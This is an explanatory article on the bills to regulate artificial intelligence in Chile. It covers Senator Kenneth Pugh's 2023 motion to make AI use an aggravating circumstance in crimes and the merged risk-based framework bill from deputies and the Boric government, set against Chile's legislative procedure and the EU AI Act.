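# Kenneth Pugh and the bills to regulate artificial intelligence in Chile

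## Who Kenneth Pugh is and how a bill becomes law in Chile

Kenneth Pugh is a retired vice admiral of the Chilean Navy who served in Chile's Senate from March 2018 to March 2026, where he worked mainly on cybersecurity and digital law. In June 2023 he and four other senators proposed making the use of artificial intelligence an aggravating circumstance in any crime, which would confine the judge to the more severe part of the penalty range. Eight deputies introduced a wider bill to regulate AI according to the risk it poses in April 2023, and President Gabriel Boric's government introduced another in May 2024, although some accounts credit Pugh with such a bill. As of early December 2026, neither approach has become law and Chile has no general AI statute.

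The law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Chile*, written some time after October 2025, found no AI-specific law in force. El Mostrador's *Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial*, an opinion column of 21 November 2026, complains that the country has rules on data and cybersecurity but still none that require anyone to evaluate and audit high-risk systems, or to disclose when such a system has influenced a public decision. That month a Senate committee sent the government's bill to the floor, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*. The government filed a replacement text on 4 December, Olmos and Rivera (2026) reported in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, so the bill is still some way from becoming law.

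### A naval officer in the Senate

Pugh was born in Valparaíso in 1959, trained as a naval weapons engineer specialising in electronics, and later took a master's degree in naval and maritime sciences. *Senador Kenneth Pugh (República de Chile)*, a short biography from Florida International University, traces his rise through the Navy. President Michelle Bachelet promoted him to rear admiral in 2009, and he became director of naval intelligence in 2010. President Sebastián Piñera made him a vice admiral in 2012. His last post was head of Navy personnel. He retired in 2014 and joined Fundación Piensa, a regional think tank.

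Pugh stood for the Senate in 2017 as an independent in the Valparaíso Region, with the support of National Renewal, a centre-right party. He received only a little over 14,000 votes. But Chile allocates seats to lists in proportion to their combined votes, and his running mate Francisco Chahuán drew enough support for Pugh to win a seat too.

In the Senate he sat on the defence committee from the start. In March 2022 he joined the Committee on Future Challenges, Science, Technology and Innovation, the committee that now handles the government's AI bill. By then he had a record in digital law. He had taken part in the 2019 law that moved the state's administrative procedures online, and he went on to promote three laws that matter more here:

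- the Computer Crimes Law of 2022, which brought Chilean offences into line with the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime;
- the Cybersecurity Framework Law of 2024, which created a National Cybersecurity Agency;
- the Personal Data Protection Law of 2024, which created a data protection authority.

These laws already apply to a good deal of AI. CMS explains that an AI system running inside a power grid or a bank falls under the cybersecurity law's duties to manage risks and report incidents, while the data protection law covers profiling, automated decisions and models trained on personal data. Ordinary criminal law also applies to people whose use of an AI system meets the definition of an offence. Someone who commits fraud with a voice-cloning tool is already liable for fraud, and the motion of June 2023 would change only the severity of the sentence.

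It is harder to say how much of this legislation is Pugh's own. FIU calls him both an author and a promoter of cybersecurity laws, but "promoter" is the safer word. Under the Constitution, a senator cannot propose a new public agency on his own initiative, so at least that part of the 2024 laws must have come from a President.

Pugh did not stand for re-election in 2025, although the Constitution allows senators a second consecutive eight-year term. He left office on 11 March 2026.

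### From proposal to law

A bill can start in either chamber of Congress. Chileans call a bill introduced by the President a message (*mensaje*) and one introduced by members of Congress a motion (*moción*). Under Article 65 of the Constitution, at most ten deputies or five senators can sign a motion. Pugh's 2023 motion had five signatures, the maximum for senators, so the number of signatures doesn't show how much support it had.

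Each bill receives a bulletin number (*boletín*), which it keeps throughout the legislative process. The numbers run in sequence, as Senado de Chile's *Glosario Legislativo (ilustrado)* (2022) explains, and a suffix marks the subject. The motion that Pugh signed is 16.021-07, where 07 stands for constitutional and criminal law. The deputies' risk-based motion is 15.869-19 and the government bill is 16.821-19, where 19 stands for science and technology. These numbers are a good starting point for checking who wrote which bill, because press reports often refer to "the AI bill" as if there were only one.

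Senado de Chile's *El camino de la ley en el Congreso Nacional* (2024), a guide for the public, divides the process into thirteen steps. In the first constitutional stage, the chamber where the bill starts sends it to a specialised committee, which has five members in the Senate and thirteen in the Chamber of Deputies. The committee hears experts and then votes "in general", on whether to legislate on the subject at all. The full chamber then takes the same vote. If the bill fails there, its supporters must wait a year before presenting it again. If it passes, members and the government can file amendments (*indicaciones*) up to a deadline. The committee and then the full chamber go through the text "in particular", article by article.

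A vote "in general" does not commit anyone to a bill's details. The Senate committee's unanimous vote on the AI bill in November 2026 was a vote in general, so it settled none of the bill's articles.

The other chamber then repeats the process in the second constitutional stage. If it approves the text unchanged, Congress sends the bill to the President. If it makes changes, the first chamber must accept them. If the first chamber refuses, a mixed committee of five senators and five deputies looks for a compromise, which both chambers must approve. Most laws need only a majority of the members present. The President has thirty days to object and may propose to remove, add or replace parts of the text. If the President does nothing in that time, the bill counts as approved. Congress can override the President's objections if two thirds of the members present in each chamber insist on the original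 text.

Article 69 of the Constitution also requires every amendment to relate directly to the bill's core ideas. Lawyers disagree about how extensively this rule allows a bill to be rewritten late in the process. Hermosilla and Jara (2022), in *Las indicaciones legislativas en el proceso de formación de la ley*, describe doubts about whether the Constitution permits an amendment that replaces an entire bill during the second stage. The replacement text of 4 December 2026 for the AI bill is such an amendment. The Chamber approved the AI bill in October 2025 and the Senate now has it, so if senators adopt the new text, the deputies will have to vote on a bill quite different from the one they passed.

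### What only the President may propose

Under Article 65, only the President may introduce bills on many subjects, including taxes, the state's finances, public-sector pay, social security and collective bargaining. The most important restriction for AI covers creating public services and paid public posts, and deciding what those services do. Congress may accept, reduce or reject what the President proposes in these areas, but it may not add to it. A motion from members of Congress that covers any of these subjects is inadmissible, according to a summary of the rules by the think tank Fundación Jaime Guzmán (2020).

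Regulating AI by risk usually requires someone to inspect companies, audit their systems and impose fines. A senator can introduce a motion that prohibits a practice, requires labels on AI-generated images or creates a new offence, but he cannot use it to set up an agency to enforce the rules, hand the job to an existing one or provide the budget. Only a government bill can do these things, so a full risk-based framework in Chile depends on the President in a way that a criminal-law motion does not.

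The constitutional limit doesn't affect a change to the Penal Code, because police, prosecutors and courts already exist and the judge simply applies a different rule at sentencing. This may help explain why, of the seven smaller pending bills that CMS lists besides the main AI bill, four would amend the Penal Code: one on AI-generated intimate images, one on impersonation, one on the misuse of AI in general, and the motion that Pugh signed. Public alarm about deepfakes and fraud would produce a similar list, so the limit is probably only part of the explanation. Still, a senator who wants to legislate on AI has fewer options in Chile than in a country where members of parliament can propose a regulator themselves.

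### Urgency, merging and idle motions

The President also has strong influence over what Congress discusses and when. When the government declares a bill urgent, the bill gets priority and a deadline, which the Senate's glossary gives as thirty days for simple urgency, fifteen for *suma* urgency and six for immediate discussion. Members of Congress cannot declare their own motions urgent, so they need either a committee chair who is willing to schedule the bill or a government that wants it.

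Congress can also process several bills on the same subject as one text. Chileans call these merged bills (*refundidos*). *ISAL N°29 semana del 03 al 07 de noviembre de 2025* (2025), a record of one week's legislative business from Segpres, the ministry that manages the government's relations with Congress, describes six separate motions by deputies to give workers leave when a pet dies. The Chamber voted on them as a single bill, with all six bulletin numbers attached, and passed it with 109 votes in favour.

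The deputies' AI motion has been merged with the government bill, so its signatories can fairly claim a part in that bill's history. The motion Pugh signed has its own bulletin number, and CMS lists it separately from those two.

A motion stays before Congress after its author leaves. In March 2026 the Senate's agenda (Senado de Chile, 2026) included a bill on urban trees by four sitting senators and one former senator, Allende. It was still in its first constitutional stage, with *suma* urgency. Its bulletin number, 14.213-12, is lower than that of any of the AI bills discussed here, so it had been pending longer than all of them. A motion can therefore win the government's backing years after members of Congress file it, even when one of them has left, though this bill still had four authors in the chamber to argue for it.

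A motion also doesn't disappear just because nobody acts on it. The Constitution's articles on law-making set no date on which an idle bill lapses, and they leave the internal handling of bills to a separate law on Congress. CMS still listed the aggravating-circumstance motion as being in its first stage more than two years after it was filed on 13 June 2023. In March 2026, Pugh lost the ability to push for it within Congress by asking for a hearing, amending the text or voting.

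### Regulating AI by risk: the European model

A risk-based framework sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and places heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. The main Chilean bill takes this approach from the EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. A system's risk level depends mostly on how it is used. Image-recognition software has no special duties attached when it sorts holiday photographs, but the Act bans police from using the same software to identify people in a public street in real time, with narrow exceptions.

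| Tier in the EU AI Act | Example | What the law requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them worse for it | A ban | 2 February 2025 |
| High risk: listed uses | Software that ranks job applicants | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and a conformity check before sale | 2 December 2027 |
| High risk: safety parts of regulated products | An AI safety component in a lift | The same duties, alongside the product's own safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
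| Limited risk | A customer-service chatbot | Telling users that they are dealing with a machine | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No duties specific to the tier | Not applicable |

Developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many purposes and power chatbots, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. Each member state must name authorities to supervise the rules. The heaviest fines, for banned uses, reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In Chile, only the President could propose provisions that gave a public body such powers.

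The original text set the two high-risk dates at August 2026 and August 2027. European companies and governments pressed for more time, and an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved both dates back. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). Since 2 December 2026, it has also banned AI apps that produce fake nude images of real people, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

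The postponement leaves Chilean legislators with less evidence about the European law than they might have expected. The duties for high-risk systems are the core of that law and the most expensive part for companies to obey, and no company will have to comply with them before December 2027. For now, arguments in Chile that the European model works, or that it stifles innovation, are based on forecasts.

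## The 2023 motion to punish crimes committed with AI more severely

The AI bill that Pugh signed has a single article, which would add a number 23 to the list of aggravating circumstances in article 12 of the Penal Code: "Committing the crime through the use of, or by means of, artificial intelligence". Unlike the European law, the bill has no risk tiers, duties for companies or regulator. Senado de Chile's *Boletín N° 16.021-07* lists the sponsors as Pugh, Luz Ebensperger, Ximena Órdenes, Ximena Rincón and Rodrigo Galilea. Ebensperger and Galilea sat on the right, Rincón in the centre and Órdenes on the centre-left, so the idea had some support across party lines.

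### Why the senators chose the Penal Code

The senators wrote that Chile had set out to update its laws on personal data, computer crime and cybersecurity, but that AI was proving harder to legislate on. They quoted two definitions of AI, neither of which appears in the proposed article. Chile's National AI Policy of 2021 defines it as a set of computing techniques that let a machine do tasks that ordinarily require intelligence, such as reasoning or learning. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines it as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set, with varying degrees of autonomy.

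The senators noted that members of Costa Rica's congress had presented a bill on AI drafted by ChatGPT, and that Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, had given a speech partly written with ChatGPT to warn about disinformation in election campaigns. They also gave a favourable example from Chile, where AI had helped in the arrest of a gang of carjackers who posted about their activities on social media. They did not describe any crime in which the offender had used AI.

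The motion's sponsors mainly argued that it was more or less impossible "for the moment" to regulate AI as a whole. AI changes quickly and has many uses, so they expected that the law would probably have to deal with each area separately. They therefore wanted to start by protecting people's rights, and they proposed harsher sentences as a deterrent.

That argument relies partly on a mistaken account of events in Europe. Citing the newspaper La Tercera, the senators wrote that on 11 May 2023 the European Parliament had voted for a regulation to ensure the ethical development of ChatGPT, and they used this as an example of legislating one area at a time. But only two of the Parliament's committees voted that day, by 84 to 7, for a negotiating position on the AI Act. The full Parliament voted on 14 June, the day after the senators filed their motion. The draft also covered much more than ChatGPT.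 Presno Linera (2023), in *La propuesta de «Ley de inteligencia artificial» europea*, describes a set of harmonised rules for AI, of which the duties for models like the one behind ChatGPT were only one part.

The European Union was attempting what the senators thought impossible, and they had noted that it aimed to adopt the first comprehensive framework. Chilean deputies had also filed a risk-based bill seven weeks earlier. Because no comprehensive AI law was in force anywhere in June 2023, and senators could not have created a regulator on their own initiative, a narrow change to criminal law was a defensible stopgap, even if the European example did not support it.

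### How an aggravating circumstance changes a sentence

Chilean law divides prison terms into grades. The three grades of lesser imprisonment (*presidio menor*) run from 61 to 540 days, from 541 days to three years, and from three years and a day to five years. The next grade up, the lowest one of greater imprisonment (*presidio mayor*), runs from five years and a day to ten years. Each offence carries one grade or several adjoining ones, and the judge then applies articles 62 to 68 of the Penal Code:

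1. Under article 62, the judge takes account of the aggravating and mitigating circumstances in the case. The Code lists them specifically, and one consequence, according to Rodríguez Collao (2011), in *Naturaleza y fundamento de las circunstancias modificatorias de la responsabilidad criminal*, is that courts are obliged to apply them.
2. Under article 63, the judge disregards an aggravating circumstance that is already part of the offence's definition, or without which nobody could commit the offence.
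3. Under article 64, a circumstance that concerns the means of committing a crime counts only against participants who knew of it in time. Someone who lends a fraudster his bank account, unaware that the fraudster is cloning voices, would not get a heavier sentence for the AI.
4. Articles 65 and 66 deal with penalties that have no range, such as life imprisonment. If the law sets a single penalty of this kind, an aggravating circumstance changes nothing.
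5. Articles 67 and 68 cover ordinary prison terms. With one aggravating circumstance and no mitigating one, the judge must stay in the upper half of the range if the offence carries a single grade. If it carries several grades, the judge must leave out the lowest.
6. With two or more aggravating circumstances and no mitigating one, the judge may go one grade above the normal maximum. If there are circumstances on both sides, the judge weighs them against each other.

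A single aggravating circumstance therefore raises the minimum sentence but not the maximum. Congress has adopted a newer, stricter rule for repeat offenders, which Besio Hernández (2025) analyses in *Aproximación al artículo 68 ter del Código Penal chileno*. Under this rule, the penalty rises by a full grade from the second conviction in which a court finds that the offender has reoffended, unless certain mitigating circumstances apply. The senators' motion has no comparable rule, so the use of AI would have only the ordinary effect of an aggravating circumstance.

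### A fraud committed with a cloned voice

Suppose a man clones a young woman's voice from videos she has posted online. He uses the cloned voice to phone her father, pretend she has had an accident and beg for 10 million pesos (about US$10,000). The father transfers the money.

Using a clone of a daughter's voice to trick her father out of money is already fraud. Caamaño-Campos (2025), in *Análisis crítico del nuevo panorama de los delitos de fraude por engaño*, divides the offence into a deception, an error, a transfer of property and a loss, each caused by the one before, together with an intention to profit. The cloned voice is the deception, and the father's belief that he is talking to his daughter is the error.

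The sentence depends on the size of the loss, which the Code measures in monthly tax units (UTM). One unit was worth 72,151 pesos in late October 2026, according to the rates shown with BioBioChile's *La inteligencia artificial no espera a Chile* (2026), so the father has lost about 139 units. The penalties below come from Academia Judicial de Chile's *Reporte de actualización normativa* (2023), a guide for judges to the reform of August 2023. The last column assumes that the use of AI is the only aggravating or mitigating circumstance.

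| Loss in UTM | Approximate loss in US dollars | Prison term now | Prison term under the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1, up to 4 | 73 to 293 | 61 to 540 days | 301 to 540 days |
| Over 4, up to 40 | 293 to 2,930 | 541 days to 3 years | About 819 days to 3 years |
| Over 40, up to 400 | 2,930 to 29,300 | 541 days to 5 years | 3 years and 1 day to 5 years |
| Over 400, up to 40,000 | 29,300 to 2.9 million | 3 years and 1 day to 5 years | 4 years and 1 day to 5 years |
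| Over 40,000 | Over 2.9 million | 3 years and 1 day to 10 years | 5 years and 1 day to 10 years |

The father's case belongs in the third row. The minimum sentence doubles, from about a year and a half to just over three years, while the maximum stays at five. A minimum above three years also affects how the offender serves the sentence. A first offender sentenced to three years or less can often get conditional remission, which means staying out of prison under fairly light supervision. For sentences between three and five years, the usual alternative to prison is intensive supervised release, which has stricter conditions.

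The effect is weaker if the caller has a clean record, which is a mitigating circumstance. Under current law, a clean record would rule out the top grade and leave a range of 541 days to three years. Under the motion, the judge would weigh it against the use of AI. If the two cancelled out, the range would be 541 days to five years, and the caller could still receive the same sentence as today.

### Crimes the rule would miss

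The senators wanted the rule to apply to crimes of every kind, but a reform that took effect soon afterwards would limit its reach. On 17 August 2023, two months after they filed the motion, Diario Oficial (2023) published Law 21.595 on economic crimes, which has its own sentencing system. Academia Judicial de Chile explains that judges who apply this system ignore the Penal Code's general list of aggravating circumstances, along with articles 65 to 69. The system covers fraud and most computer crimes when someone commits them through a position in a company or for a company's benefit.

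If a sales director at a large firm used cloned voices to cheat customers, number 23 would not affect his sentence. It would apply to a fraudster working alone and, as Besio Hernández notes of the general rules, to some offences committed within very small firms. The director could still face a heavier sentence, because the economic-crimes law has its own aggravating circumstances, including a senior position and a large loss. But if the senators wanted the use of AI to be an aggravating circumstance under that law too, their text would need to amend it.

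The rule also does not address harm that no person intended. It only increases the sentences of people who have committed an offence, so it would not apply if an AI agent emptied a bank account and no human was guilty of a crime. *Responsabilidad penal en la era de la inteligencia artificial* (Aguilar Campos and Alé Martínez, 2025) examines how criminal responsibility might apply to AI systems themselves and to the people who design, program or use them.

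### What counts as using AI

The motion's biggest weakness is that its article does not define AI. Judges could look to the two definitions in the senators' explanation, but neither would be binding, and both are very broad. The senators gave route recommendations as an everyday example of AI, so their rule, read literally, could mean a longer sentence for a burglar who used a navigation app to find the house.

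A court could sensibly avoid that result by holding that a burglar doesn't break in "by means of" a route planner, which only helped him prepare. The question is harder if a fraudster uses a spelling checker to polish an email that pretends to come from a bank, because the email is the deception itself and the software made it more convincing. AI is now built into phones, search engines and office programs, so arguments like this could come up in a large share of fraud trials.

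Courts must apply the listed aggravating circumstances, so a judge who thought the use of AI was trivial would have no obvious ground for ignoring it. The Penal Code already addresses a similar problem in number 12 of the same article, which makes committing a crime at night an aggravating circumstance but lets the court disregard it depending on the nature of the crime. The senators could have used the same exception, or limited their rule to cases where AI made the harm worse or the offender harder to catch.

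Legislators elsewhere have tried slightly different wording. Cámara de Representantes de Puerto Rico's *P. de la C. 1961* (2023), a bill from December 2023, proposes almost the same aggravating circumstance but adds a definition of AI to the penal code. In 2025 Peru enacted a rule of this kind that covers the "misuse" of AI or similar technologies in carrying out an offence, as the law firm Osterling explains in *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial será agravante en la comisión de delitos* (2025). "Misuse" adds little, since any use of AI to commit a crime is arguably misuse. A definition might not narrow the rule much either. *Criminalidad en tiempos de ChatGPT* (2025), a study of the Peruvian rule, quotes an earlier law that defines AI as an emerging general-purpose technology, which would exclude hardly anything.

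Article 63 would exclude some cases from number 23. It probably wouldn't help the caller with the cloned voice, because people can commit fraud without AI, although his lawyer might argue that the court had already counted the deception once. It would matter more for offences that mention AI in their definition. If Congress passes the pending bill on AI-generated intimate images, for instance, prosecutors could not use the AI a second time to lengthen the sentence. Number 23 would therefore apply to fewer cases as Congress creates more AI-specific offences.

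### Would it deter anyone?

There is a reasonable case for the rule. People have always relied on recognizing each other's voices, and a cloned voice defeats that check. Software also lets one fraudster try the same trick on thousands of families. A general rule would cover crimes that nobody has thought of, without waiting for Congress to define each one. The Code already treats some means as aggravating, including fire, poison and carrying a weapon.

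The comparison with weapons is not very convincing, though. Fire and poison are dangerous whoever uses them, but an AI program that can fake a voice can also correct punctuation. Judges can also consider the extent of the harm within the normal sentencing range, and the penalty for fraud rises with the amount stolen, so an offender who uses AI to steal more already faces a longer sentence.

The senators offered no figures on AI-assisted crime in Chile and no evidence that longer sentences would reduce it. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Article 12 would probably do little to deter someone who runs voice scams from another country. Peru may eventually provide some evidence, but simply comparing recorded cases before and after its law would be unreliable, because police have more reason to record the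 use of AI once it affects the sentence.

No published legal commentary on the Chilean motion was found, so these objections come mainly from the motion's text and the wider sentencing rules. Chilean deputies have taken another approach to cloned voices. Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026) reported that they approved a deepfake bill in general by 128 votes in July 2026. The bill creates a right to "digital integrity" and places requirements on platforms and content creators. The right covers a person's image, body and voice, and heirs can enforce it after a death, according to Inversor Latam's *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (2026). In the example above, the bill would give the daughter a claim over her own voice, which the senators' motion would not.

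### The motion's fate and what else Pugh signed

There is no sign that the Senate has voted on the motion, and at least two of its five sponsors have since left Congress. Senado de Chile (2026), a list of bills ready for Senate debate in August 2026, refers to Pugh and Galilea as former senators. The list includes another motion Pugh signed, on the use of force by the armed forces and police (Bulletin 16.079-02). Although that motion has a later bulletin number than the AI motion, a committee had already reported on it and it was awaiting a vote in general. Pugh's departure may therefore not be what is holding up the AI motion.

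Deputies filed a motion with a similar aim on 15 May 2023, four weeks before the senators filed theirs. Pulso Legislativo FADMED's *Ficha Legislativa* (2023), a summary from the Catholic University's medical faculty, says the motion (Bulletin 15.935-07) aims to punish the misuse of AI through the Penal Code. It lists nine deputies as the motion's authors and does not include Pugh.

Bulletin 16.021-07 is the only AI motion Pugh is known to have signed. He may have signed others before he left in March 2026, but no Senate motion for a framework law with his name on it is known. One of the two known framework bills came from the government. The other is a deputies' motion, and Pulso Legislativo FADMED does not list him as an author.

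In slides published by the business association ICARE (2024), Science Minister Aisén Etcheverry named two sources in Congress for the government's bill: the deputies' motion and a Senate working group of more than 100 specialists in five subgroups. She did not name a Senate motion. The working group may explain why some accounts credit Pugh with a risk-based bill, since he sat on the Senate's science and technology committee at the time. But even if he took part in the group, that would not mean he wrote or signed a bill.

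## The risk-based framework proposed by deputies and by the Boric government

Eight deputies filed the first of Chile's two framework bills, Bulletin 15.869-19, on 24 April 2023. Pulso Legislativo FADMED names them as Eric Aedo (Christian Democrat), Tomás Lagomarsino and Erika Olivera (independents), Karen Medina and Rubén Darío Oyarzo (Party of the People), Cosme Mellado (Radical), Marisela Santibáñez (Communist) and Nelson Venegas (Socialist). President Boric's government followed with Bulletin 16.821-19 on 7 May 2024, and Congress merged the two. Both bills sort AI by risk, but the deputies wanted the state to approve every system in advance, while the government wanted companies to classify their own systems and pay fines if they broke the rules.

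### A permit for every system

In their motion, Diario Constitucional's *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, the deputies wrote that they had based it on the European regulation. That regulation was still a draft, proposed by the European Commission in 2021, though the deputies thought the European Parliament had adopted it that year. Their definition of AI closely follows the draft and covers software that uses machine learning, logic-based methods or statistics.

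The permit system went well beyond the European draft. Anyone who wanted to develop, sell, distribute or use an AI system in Chile would first need a permit from a National Artificial Intelligence Commission. The science minister would chair it and appoint six other members, all unpaid, on the recommendation of the science committees of both chambers and the council of university rectors. The commission would have 60 days to approve an application, reject it or raise queries. A permit would last five years, and any substantial change to the system would require a new one.

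The permit requirement probably would not have worked, because the motion counts anyone who uses an AI system as a user. Read literally, it would require a student to get a permit to ask a chatbot about her homework. Acuna (2023), a computing specialist at the University of Santiago who addressed the Chamber's science committee that October, supported the aim of preventing misuse but criticised article 2, which contains the definitions. Unpaid members would keep the cost down, but the motion also faced a constitutional difficulty, because only the President may propose new functions for a public service and licensing every AI system in the country looks like a new function.

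Under the deputies' motion, most breaches would carry a fine of 200 UTM, about US$14,600 at the late October 2026 rates shown by BioBioChile, regardless of the company's size. Developing, selling or using a banned system would be a crime punishable by five years and a day to ten years in prison, a harsher penalty than any in the motion Pugh signed.

### The government drops the permits

Science Minister Aisén Etcheverry said companies would classify their own systems against an official list of risks and would not need certification before putting a product on the market, Semanario Local reported.

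The bill, in Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), applies to companies, public bodies and individuals who supply AI systems in Chile or use them there for more than private purposes. It also covers foreign suppliers if someone uses their systems' output in Chile. It exempts national defence, research before a product's release and most open-source components. The Defence Ministry would list the exempt military systems in a confidential resolution, so outsiders could not tell how far the defence exemption went.

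The four categories resemble the European tiers. Etcheverry contrasted an algorithm meant to influence people's emotions with one that recommends music, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024). The other examples below illustrate the bill's definitions.

| Category | Example | What the bill requires | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
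| Unacceptable risk | A face-recognition database built from photographs gathered indiscriminately online | A ban | 20,000 UTM (about US$1.46 million) |
| High risk | Software that ranks job applicants, if the ministry lists it | Risk management, data checks, documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight and security | 10,000 UTM (about US$732,000) |
| Limited risk | A customer-service chatbot | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine | 5,000 UTM (about US$366,000) |
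| No evident risk | A music recommender | General principles only | None specified |

Some of the bans in the government's bill are broader than those in the deputies' motion. Social scoring, for instance, would be illegal for companies as well as public authorities. The government was more permissive on police surveillance. Its bill bans live biometric identification in public places but exempts police and prosecutors who use it to prevent or investigate crimes, without the court order the deputies would have required.

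The bill leaves the list of high-risk uses to a regulation. An advisory council of officials, academics and representatives of industry and civil society would propose the list, and the Science Ministry would issue it within twelve months of the law's publication. But the law would take effect on the first working day of the calendar year after publication. If it were published in November, the high-risk duties could be in force for most of a year before companies knew which uses they covered.

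An operator whose high-risk system breaks the rules must switch it off, withdraw it or recall it. Anyone who spots a serious incident, such as a death or a violation of fundamental rights, may report it to the data protection agency, which then alerts the operator. Reporting is voluntary, even for the company responsible. The operator must notify the people affected within 72 hours of learning of the incident, but the bill doesn't list failure to notify them as an offence. The deputies' proposal would have made reporting compulsory and suspended the system while the commission investigated.

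The government also wanted to encourage new products. Public bodies could set up controlled test environments, where a company that followed an agreed plan in good faith would be exempt from fines but still liable for any damage. Small firms would get priority access and training, and could face lighter rules for high-risk systems.

The government chose the data protection agency as enforcer because AI systems depend on data. Congress was still creating the agency at the time, and the agency may start late. In October 2026 a Senate committee backed, in general, a bill to delay the data protection law until December 2027, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). The fines are also small for a multinational. The agency must consider a company's sales when setting a fine but cannot exceed the cap, whereas European fines can rise with worldwide turnover.

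### A hiring tool under the 2023 and 2024 designs

Suppose a supermarket chain in Santiago buys software from a Spanish company to read CVs and rank job applicants. The company trained it on past hiring decisions, and the software gives lower scores to women who have taken time off to raise children.

The 2023 motion lists hiring as a high-risk use. The Spanish company would need a permit to sell the tool, and the chain would need one to use it. The commission could run test CVs through the software, and it would require a plan for detecting bias, automatic logs and a button to switch the system off. The review could take 120 days, including queries and replies. The commission might find the bias if its members had the expertise to look for it. If they missed it, the rejected women would have little recourse under the motion, which gives them no right to compensation.

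Under the 2024 bill, nobody outside the two companies would have to check the tool before the chain used it. If the ministry put hiring software on its list, as it probably would since the European law does, the company and the chain would have to check the data, document the system and let trained staff supervise it. A rejected applicant could complain to the agency or sue for damages, and the fine could be fifty times the one in the deputies' motion.

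If the ministry left hiring software off the list, the general principle of non-discrimination would still apply, but the bill sets no fine for breaching a principle alone. If the software also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, the ban on inferring emotions in workplaces might apply, though the chain could argue that an applicant at home is not in a workplace.

Under the 2024 design, a woman who receives a rejection email cannot easily know that software marked her down, or why. The agency can open a case on its own initiative, but only if it has enough staff to look for such cases.

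### What the Chamber changed

The government bill spent 17 months in the Chamber. According to *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, a Catholic University study by Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), the science committee heard more than 35 people and organisations on AI regulation in 2023 and 2024, and the government amended its bill five times. The full Chamber first voted in August 2025 and sent the text back to committee (The Sociable, *Balancing innovation and ethics*, 2025). It passed the merged bill on 13 October (Digital Policy Alert, *Draft law on AI regulation*).

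The approved text has 18 permanent articles, down from 31 in the original. The study and CADE's *Chile’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* describe several changes of substance:

- Deputies removed the advisory council that was to propose the list of high-risk uses.
- They required labels or notices for AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images, video and text.
- They gave a larger role to the Transparency Council, which oversees access to public information.
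- They added copyright violations to the definition of an incident.
- They committed the state to promoting AI and the infrastructure it needs.

The general definition of high risk also changed. The original covered harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and consumers, while the approved version mentions only fundamental rights. The practical effect may be small, because the Constitution protects life, health and a clean environment as rights, but consumer complaints could be harder to fit under the new definition.

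Accounts differ on who would enforce the approved text. CADE reports that a dedicated enforcement authority "did not advance", while Chambers' legal guide *Technology M and A 2026* (December 2025) still names the data protection agency. Both may be right. The government had never proposed a new authority just for AI, so deputies could have rejected that idea and left the agency in charge.

### The Senate's experts and Pugh

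The presidential message credits the Senate's science and technology committee with gathering more than 120 professionals in 2023, from philosophers and journalists to engineers, but does not specify which provisions came from them. The Science Ministry's mid-2025 slides, CCS's *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, also state that the bill incorporates the committee's work, but give no details.

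The experts' conclusions, as Amunátegui and colleagues summarise them, only partly match the bill. The experts agreed that Chile should regulate the basic principles of AI, and the bill lists such principles. But they also discussed replacing risk levels with rules about the harm AI causes. The committee's published position was that Chile was not ready for a framework law and should look for gaps in its existing laws, but the government went ahead with both a framework law and risk levels.

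Pugh sat on that committee, but neither the message nor the slides name him, and nothing found so far connects him with any article of the government bill. If anything, the committee's advice is closer to the area-by-area approach of the motion he signed, so it gives little reason to credit him with the risk-based framework.

### How the framework differs from the aggravating-circumstance motion

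| | Deputies' motion | Government bill | Aggravating-circumstance motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Everyone who develops, sells or uses AI | Suppliers and non-private users of AI | People who commit crimes using AI |
| When it acts | Before development, sale or use | From design onwards, with inspections and fines later | After a crime |
| Main sanction | Fines, and prison for banned systems | Administrative fines and civil damages | A higher minimum prison sentence |
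| Who applies it | A national commission and the criminal courts | The data protection agency and the civil courts | The criminal courts |

Congress never merged the senators' motion with the two framework bills, but the approaches could coexist because they apply to different people at different times. The Chamber's text would require makers of voice-cloning tools to label synthetic audio. The fraudster who clones a daughter's voice would ignore that rule, but the senators' motion would raise his minimum sentence. The motion would not affect the supermarket's hiring tool unless someone had committed a crime, and a biased ranking is not normally a crime.

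A framework law might help with the motion's biggest weakness, its lack of a definition of AI. The government bill defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition applies only "for the purposes of this law", so criminal courts would not have to use it, but they could refer to it. It would still cover the navigation app, which makes recommendations.

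A person who faced both an administrative fine and a longer sentence for the same use of AI might argue that the state was punishing him twice. This would matter mostly for people working alone, since in a larger business the company would usually pay the fine and an individual would receive the sentence.

### Objections to a single law for all AI

The Catholic University study contains the most thorough criticism of the merged bill. It compares a framework law for AI to a framework law for electricity or mathematics. The study argues that a chatbot that answers customers' questions and one that assists in surgery raise different legal problems, and that consumer and health regulators already deal with those problems. It also argues that a general law would add costs and create disputes over which regulator is in charge. It favors amending the laws for each sector where there is a gap.

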